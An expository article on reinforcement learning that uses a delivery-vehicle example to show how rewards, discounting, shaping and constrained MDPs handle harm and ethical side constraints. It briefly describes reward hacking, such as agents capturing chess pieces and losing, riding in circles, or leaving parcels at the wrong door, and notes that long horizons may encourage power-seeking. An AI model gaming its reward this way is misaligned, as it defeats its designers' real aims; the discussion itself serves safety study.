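# Long-term planning, ethical constraints and trade-offs in reinforcement learning

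## What a reinforcement learning agent maximises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a large total numerical reward. After each action, the agent receives a number and faces a new situation. Over many rounds it adjusts its choices to increase the total, without ever being shown the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes such programs that play backgammon and Go, tailor web services to their users and learn to soar on rising air.

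The designer writes the reward, which is a number. The designer must express everything they want from the agent, including that it should not hurt people while pursuing its goal, through that number or some addition to the basic scheme.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the situations the agent may be in), a set of actions, and a transition probability P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward r for each step, which is always a single number, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, explained below.

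Sutton and Barto illustrate the model with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go home to recharge. Searching on a high charge leaves the charge high with some probability and low otherwise. Searching on a low charge may drain the battery, and then someone has to rescue the robot. Each can earns a reward of 1 and each rescue a reward of −3, so one rescue cancels out the reward from three cans.

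"Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, so that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For example, if worn brakes make a vehicle more dangerous, the state has to include the wear.

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is the sum of that stream from some moment t onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

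Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Some tasks break naturally into episodes, such as one game or one delivery, and the sum of rewards may then stop at the end of the episode without discounting. When a task never ends, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite.

Each return contains the next one, since Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, so returns are easiest to compute backwards. Take γ = 0.5 and the five rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2. The return is 2 before the last reward and 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 before the fourth. Continuing backwards gives 8, 6 and finally 2 at the start, so the later rewards outweigh the initial loss of 1 even after discounting.

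### Value and the Bellman equation

The agent cannot know its return in advance, because the environment involves chance and the policy may too. It works with the expected return, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The value of a state under policy π is the expected return from that state onwards:

Vπ(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … | Sₜ = s]

Here E stands for the expectation when the agent follows π. Because returns nest inside one another, values do too, and this gives the Bellman equation:

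Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γVπ(s′)]

The value of a state equals the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over the agent's possible actions and their possible outcomes.

Value and reward can differ widely. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent moves about a grid of 25 cells with γ = 0.9. Any move from one special cell gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to a cell on the bottom edge, where bumping into the wall gives a reward of −1. If the agent moves at random, the landing cell has a value of −1.3, so the special cell has a value of 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward. If the agent acts optimally, the landing cell has a value of 16.0 and the special cell has a value of 10 + 0.9 × 16.0 = 24.4. The grid's rewards are the same in both cases, but the agent's behaviour changes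 which ones it can expect to receive later.

The best achievable values satisfy a variant of the equation, in which the agent takes the best action and so no longer averages over its policy:

V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV∗(s′)]

A policy that always picks an action attaining this maximum is optimal. Choosing the action requires looking only one step ahead, because V∗(s′) already includes the expected rewards from later steps.

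### Planning with a model and learning from experience

A designer who knows the transition probabilities and rewards has a model, and can in principle solve the last equation before the agent acts, which is called planning. Sutton and Barto warn that this relies on three assumptions that rarely all hold: accurate knowledge of the environment, enough computing power, and a state with the Markov property. Backgammon satisfies the first and third, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimated that an exact solution would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time.

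Without a model, the agent has to learn from experience. The simplest method keeps an average of the returns that followed each state. With more visits, this average converges on the state's value under the policy. Other methods learn a model from experience and use it to plan. The difference matters ethically because an agent that plans with a model can calculate that an action is dangerous, whereas one that learns only from its own experience has to take the action to find out.

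### The reward hypothesis

The use of a single number rests on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's 2004 claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Whether one number is enough is disputed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives conditions under which the claim holds, while *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to goals that it excludes.

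The approach has worked well in practice. Researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding them in proportion to their forward motion, and to leave a maze quickly by giving them a reward of −1 for every step spent inside. The natural reward in chess is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Sutton and Barto advise against extra rewards for capturing pieces, because the agent might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Researchers now call this kind of failure reward hacking.

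### Consequences, side constraints and trade-offs

Moral philosophers disagree about what makes an act right, and consequentialists judge acts by their results. In the maximising version of this view, according to a Pomona College course page, the right action produces more good than the available alternatives, once its bad effects are subtracted. A reinforcement learning agent's objective is very nearly the same, with the expected sum of rewards in place of good.

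The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known statement of a rival view. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he held that people's rights work as side constraints, which are moral limits on what one may do in pursuit of a goal rather than further goals to weigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains the difference with a case in which A can stop W from killing three people only by killing a fourth, B. Three killings are worse than one, but the constraint still forbids A to kill B, because A's duty is to refrain from killing, not to minimise the number of killings. Nozick called the second idea a "utilitarianism of rights", which a University at Buffalo teaching module contrasts with his own view.

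His argument starts from the fact that people lead separate lives. One person may sensibly accept a pain now to avoid a worse one later, because the same person bears the cost and gets the benefit. When B suffers so that others gain, no larger being exists for whom the bargain pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is too quick, since a utilitarian need not believe in any such being: it is enough to hold that smaller total costs are better, whoever bears them. Nor is Nozick's own position as rigid as the killing case suggests. He leaves room for an exception where respecting a right would bring on "catastrophic moral horror", and in a chapter on risk he lets people cross some moral boundaries without consent provided that they pay due compensation. (Killing stays out of reach, there being no way to compensate the dead.)

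A trade-off is a choice in which more of one good thing means less of another, such as when faster deliveries cause more injuries. Consequentialists settle trade-offs by comparing how much is gained and lost. Side constraints forbid some of these exchanges.

A standard reward has only one way of handling all this. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the expected return, up to a constant factor, as

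J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ x(s,a) r(s,a)

where x(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Everything enters as a frequency multiplied by a reward. A parcel delivered and a person hurt are terms in the same sum, and enough of the first will cancel the second.

In Nozick's case, suppose the reward is −1 for every killing, whoever commits it. Killing B then scores −1 and standing by scores −3, so the agent kills B, as a utilitarianism of rights would require. The designer might instead penalise only the agent's own killings. Standing by then scores 0, so the agent leaves B alone. But it would still kill if B's death carried a reward of 2, or if one killing today would spare it from committing two tomorrow (with γ close to 1). An agent that maximises a sum of rewards will incur a penalty whenever the gain outweighs it.

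A large enough penalty can often produce the same behaviour as a ban. It does so where a harmless course of action exists and the possible gains are bounded. To set the penalty, however, the designer has to know how large the gains can get, which a side constraint in Nozick's sense does not require. The designer cannot avoid this by making the penalty infinite, because rewards in the standard model are finite numbers.

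### Three routes for a delivery vehicle

In a small example with invented numbers, a self-driving delivery vehicle at a depot chooses one of three routes for each delivery. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and has a 0.10 chance of injuring someone. The middle route earns 6 with a 0.05 chance of injury, and the slow route earns 4 and injures nobody. The vehicle completes the delivery and collects the reward even if it injures someone.

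As an MDP, this problem has one state in which the agent chooses, three actions, and two possible endings, with or without an injury. Each episode lasts one step, so discounting has no effect and the Bellman equation reduces to choosing the largest of three rewards, V∗(depot) = max{10, 6, 4} = 10. An agent rewarded only for deliveries therefore takes the fast route every time. Over 1,000 deliveries it earns 10,000 and injures 100 people on average, whereas the slow route would have earned 4,000 and injured no one. The algorithm has correctly maximised the reward it was given, but injuries affect only the transition probabilities and not the reward, so they have no effect on the choice.

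The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for each injury. The expected return of a route is then its reward minus the penalty times the chance of injury.

| Route | Chance of injury | Expected return, no penalty | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.05 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Slow | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent still takes the fast route when the penalty is 20 per injury, but takes the slow one when the penalty is 100. At 60, both routes have an expected return of 4. With a penalty of 100, the agent behaves as if somebody had forbidden it to risk injury, but a change in the rewards can end this behaviour. If an impatient customer raises the reward on the fast route from 10 to 20, that route's expected return becomes 10 and the agent goes back to it.

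Even this simple case leaves the designer with several decisions. If injuries lead the city to withdraw the operator's licence a year later, the agent has to plan far enough ahead to weigh that loss against today's reward of 10. A designer who wants to limit injuries instead of penalising them must decide what the limit covers: the average number of injuries over many deliveries, the risk on any single trip, or any use of the fast route. If some risk is acceptable in return for some benefit, someone has to choose the exchange rate between them, and rates of 20 and 100 give opposite answers. The table also supplies the probabilities, which a real operator would have to estimate. After ten trips on the fast route, there is about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that the vehicle has injured no one, in which case its record would look as clean as the slow route's. The reward of 10 is also only a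 stand-in for good service to customers, and if the vehicle can collect it by leaving parcels at the wrong door, it may learn to do that.

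## Making distant consequences count: discounting and planning

Suppose that injuries on the fast route cause the delivery vehicle's operator to lose its licence a year later. Whether the agent takes this into account depends on how much weight its return gives to a loss a year away, and on whether it can predict that an injury today will lead to that loss. The discount factor sets the weight. If discounting shrinks the loss to almost nothing, the agent will accept it even if it predicts it perfectly. The ability to predict the loss depends on what the agent has experienced and on how it learns or plans. Without that ability, the agent can cause the loss even if it values next year as highly as today.

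### The effective horizon

An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever has a return of S = 1 + γ + γ² + … Multiplying this sum by γ gives the same sum without its first term, so γS = S − 1 and

S = 1/(1 − γ)

This number is the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9, 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. The agent chooses roughly as if it counted that many steps in full and ignored the rest, but later steps still have some weight. When γ is 0.99, the steps after the first hundred hold 37 per cent of the total (0.99¹⁰⁰). *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) bounds the contribution of all steps after step τ by γ^τ r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible size of a reward. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, all the steps after the five-hundredth can together change the return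 by at most 0.66, while the largest possible return is 100.

If an action gives a reward of 10 immediately and a penalty of 1,000 for harm 500 steps later, its return is 10 − 1,000γ⁵⁰⁰. Declining the action gives a return of 0.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of the harm | Does the agent take the action? | Discounted cost of one certain injury at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.04 | Yes | 0.00004 |
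| 0.99 | 100 | 6.6 | Yes | 0.0066 |
| 0.991 | 111 | 10.9 | No | 0.011 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 606 | No | 0.61 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted harm is about 6.6, less than the immediate 10, so the agent takes the action even though it predicts the harm exactly. At 0.999 the discounted harm is about 606, and the agent does not take it. The decision changes at γ = 0.01^(1/500), or about 0.9908, so a programmer who lowers the discount factor from 0.991 to 0.99 to speed up training also reverses the decision.

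The discount also applies per step, not per hour. If an engineer makes the agent decide twice as often and leaves γ at 0.99, the same harm lies 1,000 steps away and its weight falls from 6.6 to 0.04.

The same thing happens to distant benefits. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes an agent that can either stay where it is for a tiny reward ε at every step or walk H steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ, staying is worth ε/(1 − γ) and walking is worth γᴴ/(1 − γ), so the agent stays whenever ε exceeds γᴴ. If H = 500 and γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.007 is enough to keep it there forever. Denis calls such discount factors myopic. The paper, which Denis labels work in progress, adds that a better discount factor may not solve the problem, because the values of a far-sighted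 and a short-sighted policy can differ by less than the learner's margin of error.

Discounting also shrinks distant harms when a designer limits harm instead of penalising it, as the last column of the table shows. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises return while keeping expected cost below a limit, and the usual definition discounts the cost as well. Suppose each injury costs 1 and the limit is 0.05. At γ = 0.99, an injury that is certain to happen at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the expected cost, so a policy that causes seven of them still meets the limit. So does a policy that causes a single injury at any step from 299 onwards, though the designer may have thought the limit capped the chance of hurting someone at 5 per cent.

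### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

One way to avoid choosing a discount factor is to rank policies by their average reward per step over an endless run:

g(π) = lim (1/T) E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T] as T → ∞

Average reward treats every date alike, but it is unaffected by anything an agent gains or loses in a finite time, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. A single payment of 10 and a single harm of 1,000 both average out to zero over infinitely many steps. An agent that maximises average reward is therefore indifferent between taking the action in the 500-step case and refusing it.

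The statistician David Blackwell proposed a stricter standard in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. In the 500-step case, refusal is best for every γ above 0.9908, so the Blackwell-optimal policy is to refuse.

Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops. The printer loop takes 5 steps and pays 5 at the end, an average of 1 per step. The mail loop takes 10 steps and pays 20, an average of 2. (The paper prints the second reward as 10, but the averages and the threshold it states require 20.) Over ten steps, the printer loop pays 5 twice and the mail loop pays 20 once, so the mail loop is better when

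20γ¹⁰ > 5γ⁵ + 5γ¹⁰

which simplifies to γ⁵ > 1/3, or γ above about 0.803. Below that, a standard agent runs the printer loop for ever and earns half of what it could. The mail loop is Blackwell optimal.

Blackwell optimality also separates policies that have the same average reward. Schneckenreither compares two loops, one with repeating rewards of 2, 0 and the other with repeating rewards of 0, 2. Both average 1, but the loop that starts with 2 has a higher discounted return at every discount factor below 1.

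To use Blackwell optimality, a designer needs to know how close to 1 the discount factor γ must be. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell optimal. They prove that it exists in any MDP with finitely many states and actions. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference between two policies' values crosses zero only finitely often, unless it is zero throughout. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, these crossings cannot continue all the way to 1, and the ranking of policies stays the same after the last one.

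Before that last crossing, the ranking can change repeatedly. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct problems with only two policies in which the best one alternates as γ rises, as many times and at whatever values they choose. A designer who finds the same behaviour at 0.9 and 0.99 therefore cannot conclude that it holds at 0.95 or 0.999. Knowing where the Blackwell-optimal policy becomes optimal is not enough either. In one of their examples it becomes optimal at 0.5, but the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75, because at that value an action with an early gain and a later loss is equally good and an algorithm may return it instead.

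In large problems the threshold may be too close to 1 to be practical. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) report in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* that the effective horizon at the threshold can grow like 2^(n/3) in a problem with n states. Leaving constants aside, that is about a million steps for 60 states, and the running time of the usual algorithms grows with the effective horizon. These are worst cases, and the threshold in the printer example is only 0.803. But a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the structure of the problem has to rely on general upper bounds, and those in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) may be exponentially close to 1.

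*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the standard to language models that reason at length before they answer, to resolve the conflict between accuracy and length. If a correct answer earns 1 and each step of reasoning discounts that reward, shorter reasoning scores higher. A low discount factor can favour a less accurate policy. When γ is below 0.95, a policy that is right only 95 per cent of the time beats one that is always right but takes one step longer. When γ is close enough to 1, the ranking depends first on accuracy, and length only separates policies that are equally accurate.

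### Arguments for and against discounting

Without discounting, the agent could not use total reward to compare a policy that earns 1 per step forever with one that earns 2, since both totals are infinite. But this is a weak reason to care less about the future, since average reward gives finite values too, and total reward is already finite in tasks that end.

Discounting also makes learning more stable. Planning algorithms apply the Bellman equation repeatedly to a table of estimated values, and Dewanto and Gallagher explain that each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in error takes about 460 rounds when γ is 0.99 and about 4,600 when it is 0.999. With average reward, the basic version of this procedure may never converge. A shorter horizon also makes the estimates less noisy, because fewer random future events affect each one.

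High discount factors also make it harder to learn which action is better. When every step gives some reward, the average reward per step, g, adds g/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, which makes the differences between actions small by comparison. In one of Schneckenreither's examples with γ = 0.99, the better action has a value of 100.502 and the worse one 100.482, and a learner has to detect that gap of 0.02 despite errors in its own estimates. His algorithm estimates the average reward separately and subtracts it. It found the optimal policy on all three of his test problems, though all three were small. A designer may still have reason to train with a low discount factor because it makes learning more stable, but that is no reason to think that a later injury matters less.

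Uncertain survival is a better argument for discounting. If the agent has a probability 1 − γ of stopping at each step, for example because somebody switches it off, then its expected undiscounted reward equals its discounted return, and γ is its chance of surviving each step. Dewanto and Gallagher note that this assumes the same chance of stopping in every state and after every action, which is wrong for a vehicle that may crash. A more basic problem is that harm can outlast the agent. Even if the operator has scrapped the vehicle by step 500, a pedestrian it injured may still be suffering, and a bridge it weakened may still fall. The agent's survival is relevant to rewards that only the agent can collect, but the discount on harm to other people should depend on the chance that the harm will not happen.

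The ethical case against discounting long predates reinforcement learning. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments merely because they come later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an injury 500 steps from now has less than 1/150 of the weight of the same injury now, although it hurts just as much. People may be free to neglect their own future, but an agent's discount factor also discounts harm to others, who didn't choose it.

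The usual reply is that an agent that never discounts can sacrifice too much now for later gains. Suppose that harming someone today incurs a penalty of 1,000 but brings in an extra reward of 0.01 per step forever. The discounted gain totals 1 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.999, so the agent refuses. Above γ = 0.99999 the gain exceeds 1,000 and the agent does the harm, as a Blackwell-optimal agent also would. A lower discount factor therefore protects the victim here, whereas a high one does in the 500-step case. A longer horizon also gives an agent more opportunities to exploit a badly written reward and, some researchers argue, a reason to seek power.

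Opponents of discounting can accept part of this reply. They can discount for the chance that an event never happens without discounting for its date. The Stern Review (2006), a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, did roughly this when it set its rate of pure time discounting at 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the possibility that humanity dies out. For a reinforcement learning agent, the natural counterpart is a separate discount factor for harm, closer to 1 than the one for task reward. However, the discounted weight of harm then grows relative to that of reward as an episode goes on, so the best action can depend on the time as well as the state. No choice of discount factor stops the agent from sacrificing a person today for a small permanent gain. Preventing that requires a limit or a prohibition of the kind Nozick had in mind.

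### Potential-based shaping

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, and an agent that explores at random may take a very long time to reach it. Designers often add small rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping, but these can easily teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent learned to ride in circles.

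Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as a rough guess at how promising the state is. For each move from s to s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

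[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it, leaving only −Φ(s₀), provided that the final state has a potential of zero (or, in an endless task, that the potentials are bounded). Every policy starts from the same s₀, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that individual steps around a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but no policy can increase its total bonus by going around the loop. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other form of bonus for moving between states can change the best policy in some MDP.

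The guarantee does not cover the speed of learning. Eric Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout as one that starts with the potentials built into its estimates. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, but according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad one can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from the useful states.

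For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot add an ethical requirement. In the three-route example, if the depot has a potential of 3 and both endings have 0, the expected returns of 10, 6 and 4 become 7, 3 and 1, and the vehicle still takes the fast route. If the designer inserts an intermediate state, "has just injured someone", with a potential of −100, then without discounting the vehicle loses 100 when it enters that state and gets 100 back when it leaves. If the designer broke the rule and left the −100 on the final state, the slow route would become best, but only because this amounts to the ordinary penalty of 100 per injury, which changes the aim. Shaping can help an agent learn sooner about a penalty that is already in the reward.

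Bonuses outside this form change behaviour, sometimes in ways the designer did not intend. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by a language model, warns that bonuses paid at every step can favour longer episodes or delay their end. For example, a delivery vehicle that earns a small bonus for each second of careful driving might keep driving to collect it and never deliver the parcel.

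### Credit assignment

To foresee a harm, an agent must first connect it with its cause. This is the credit assignment problem. If the operator loses its licence at step 500, the agent has taken 500 actions by then, most of them harmless.

The simple method of averaging returns credits the whole return to every action after an episode ends. With enough episodes, harmless actions occur at about the same rate in episodes with the loss as in those without it, and their averages even out. But returns over 500 steps vary widely by chance, so this may take a very large number of episodes.

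Temporal-difference learning updates its estimates after each step, without waiting for the full return. It moves the estimate V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In its simplest form, the effect of a harm spreads back by one state per pass. The first loss of the licence changes only the estimate for the state just before it, the next pass changes the one before that, and the estimate for the starting state changes only after some 500 passes along the same path. Most current methods mix one-step updates with full returns using a setting λ, where 0 gives the one-step method and 1 gives the full return.

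When an estimate is trained on other estimates, its targets shift as those estimates change. A change in the estimate k steps ahead alters the present target by a factor that includes γᵏ. For k = 32, this factor is 21 times larger at γ = 0.99 than at 0.9, so learners with longer horizons have less stable targets. In *Short-to-Long*, Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026) try to combine the stability of a short horizon with the foresight of a long one. Their system trains four neural networks on the same experience, with effective horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network passes its internal features to the one with the next longer horizon, but errors in the longer-horizon network do not flow back to change the shorter one. Only the network with the 100-step horizon chooses actions.

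The NVIDIA researchers compared this system with a strong single-network agent on 57 Atari video games, using four matched runs per game. The system did better on 40 games. The median gain was 0.049 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, and the mean final score rose from 0.93 to 1.06. The single network still did worse when it had as many parameters as the four together, and setting all four discount factors to 0.99 removed part of the gain. On simulated walking and running tasks, the new method finished ahead in 465 of 720 matched pairs of runs, though on average it was behind during the first half of training. The experiments show that a designer can choose the horizon for learning separately from the horizon for acting. But the agent still acts with γ = 0.99, so a harm of 1,000 that is 500 steps away would count as 6.6.

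In some domains, though seldom for ethical harms, a checker can identify the step that went wrong. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) deals with long mathematical proofs, which the program Lean verifies line by line. The paper describes an ideal potential that would rise along the correct part of a proof and collapse at the first error, so that the shaping reward would penalize exactly that step. Computing this potential requires the true values of the states, which nobody has, and the paper uses the idea as a guide without claiming the guarantee of Ng and colleagues.

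### Planning with a learned model

An agent with a model of its environment can predict harms before it acts, whereas credit assignment traces harms that have already happened back to earlier actions. The rules of real environments are rarely available in full, so recent systems learn the model from data.

MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), combines a learned model with tree search. One network turns an observation, such as a board position, into a list of numbers that serves as an internal state. A second network predicts the next internal state and the reward from an internal state and a possible action. A third estimates how good each state is and which actions look promising. The search uses these networks to build a tree of imagined futures. It follows promising or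 little-explored branches down to a new state, estimates that state's value and uses the result to update its estimates for every earlier choice on the branch. After many such passes, the agent usually plays the move that the search visited most often. Training adjusts the networks so that their predictions fit the observed rewards and the search's results.

MuZero matched the best programs at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules during its search. Its model predicts only rewards, values and moves, and does not need to represent anything else. In the three-route example, a similar agent rewarded only for deliveries would not need to model injuries, so deeper search would not reveal them.

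The Dreamer family of agents, which began with *Dream to Control* (2020) by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns a fuller model that can also reconstruct what the agent sees. Dreamer trains its policy on imagined episodes, typically 15 steps long, instead of searching before each move. It uses a learned value estimate to account for rewards after the last imagined step. The third version, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner and colleagues, 2025), handled more than 150 tasks with one set of settings and was the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained its successor, Dreamer 4, on recordings. It also collected diamonds, a task that requires more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions in sequence, without playing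 the game during training. This approach is ethically attractive because an agent that practises in imagination hurts nobody while it learns. But an agent trained on recordings can't reliably learn about accidents that the recordings don't contain.

### How model errors compound

A model that is nearly right at each step can be badly wrong about a long plan. If it predicts the next state correctly 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake makes every later prediction wrong, the whole forecast is right with probability 0.86 after 15 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.0066 after 500.

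The effect on estimated values follows from a short calculation. If the model gives the wrong probabilities for the next state by at most ε at each step, then after t steps its forecast is off by at most tε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated return is at most

Σ γᵗ tε = εγ/(1 − γ)²

For ε = 0.0001, this comes to about 1 on a scale that runs to 100 when γ = 0.99, and about 100 on a scale that runs to 1,000 when γ = 0.999. Extending the horizon tenfold can thus increase the error a hundredfold in absolute terms and tenfold relative to the scale. This practical argument for a short planning horizon conflicts with the ethical argument for a long one.

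Optimisation makes matters worse, because a planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted return, and that tends to be a plan whose return the model overestimates. Suppose the vehicle can choose among ten fast routes, each with a 0.10 chance of injury per trip, and has driven each one ten times. Each route has a 35 per cent chance of an injury-free record, as before, so the chance that at least one of the ten has such a record is about 99 per cent. An agent that trusts its records will almost always find a fast route that looks perfectly safe, and will keep taking it until someone is injured.

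An agent can guard against errors in its model by planning only a few steps ahead and planning again after each real step, so that errors have no time to build up. It can also train several models and avoid plans on which their predictions disagree. A third option, used by MuZero and Dreamer, is to forecast a short way ahead and use a learned value estimate for everything beyond that. This method relies again on credit assignment, because the value estimate accounts for a harm at step 500 only if something like it occurred in the data.

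### Subgoals

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a long task into subgoals. A high-level policy picks a subgoal, such as a place to reach, and a low-level policy chooses the movements that lead there. A task of several hundred steps then becomes a handful of high-level decisions, so credit for the outcome has to be passed back through fewer steps.

The scheme fails if the high level keeps choosing subgoals that the low level cannot reach. In *Strict Subgoal Execution*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace much of this problem to hindsight relabelling, a common training technique that treats wherever the agent ended up as if it had been the goal. This teaches the low level useful movements, but at the high level it makes failures look like successes, so the agent keeps choosing unreachable subgoals.

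Their method is stricter. The high-level policy chooses a subgoal, and an algorithm finds the shortest path to it across a map of landmarks. The low-level policy then follows the landmarks one by one. If it reaches the subgoal, the high-level policy receives all the reward collected on the way and the episode continues. Otherwise, the high-level policy receives nothing and the episode ends, though the system records the last landmark reached as a smaller success. A separate exploration policy sends the agent to places it has rarely visited. The planner also lengthens paths on its map through areas where the agent has often failed, so it learns to avoid them.

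Hwang and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks, with five runs each, against seven earlier methods. Five tasks put a four-legged robot in a maze, two added keys that it had to collect first, and two used a robot that had to reach targets past obstacles. The method had the highest success rate on every task, and most of the earlier ones largely failed on the tasks with intermediate goals. In the maze with two keys, the agent could reach the first key after about 1 million training steps and both keys after 1.5 million. After 3 million, it completed the task in three high-level decisions. When the researchers restored hindsight relabelling at the high level, the agent did not learn this task at all. In all nine tasks, the agent had advance information about which positions it could choose as goals.

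Subgoals also affect how much future consequences count. If the high-level policy discounts once per decision, a harm that is 500 movements but only three decisions away keeps 0.99³, or 97 per cent, of its weight. The harm of 1,000 then counts as 970, instead of the 6.6 that results from discounting at every movement. This holds only if the harm appears in the reward that the high level receives. The map of failures cannot replace that reward, because it records where the agent got stuck or fell short of its subgoal, so a robot that knocks someone over and still arrives counts as a success.

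## Limits on expected harm

To set a fixed penalty, the designer must decide how much reward would offset an injury, and in the three-route example penalties of 20 and 100 led to opposite behaviour. Many people would find it easier to say how much harm is too much. Reinforcement learning has a standard model for this, in which the designer sets a limit on harm and the agent earns as much reward as it can without exceeding it.

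### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP, or CMDP, keeps harm separate from reward. Each step produces a cost c as well as a reward, for example 1 for an injury and 0 otherwise. Every policy then has an expected cost alongside its expected return:

J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The agent's task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. A designer can also define several costs, each with its own limit. Eitan Altman set out the theory in his book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), and most research on safe reinforcement learning now builds on it.

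Suppose the delivery vehicle has a limit of 0.05 expected injuries per trip. The fast route has a reward of 10 but exceeds the limit, with 0.10 expected injuries. The middle route meets the limit exactly and has a reward of 6, while the slow route has a reward of 4 and no expected injuries. The best policy is to choose between the fast and slow routes at random, with equal probability. Its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, and its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

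Tossing the coin is better than taking the middle route because the fast route gains more for each unit of permitted harm. Compared with the slow route, the fast route earns 6 more for an extra risk of 0.10, which is 60 per expected injury. The middle route earns 2 more than the slow route for an extra risk of 0.05, which is 40 per expected injury.

| Policy | Expected harm | Expected reward | Within the limit? | Penalty per injury at which it is best |
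|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.10 | 10 | No | Below 60 |
| Always middle | 0.05 | 6 | Yes | None |
| Always slow | 0 | 4 | Yes | Above 60 |
| Fair coin, fast or slow | 0.05 | 7 | Yes | Exactly 60, tied with always fast and always slow |

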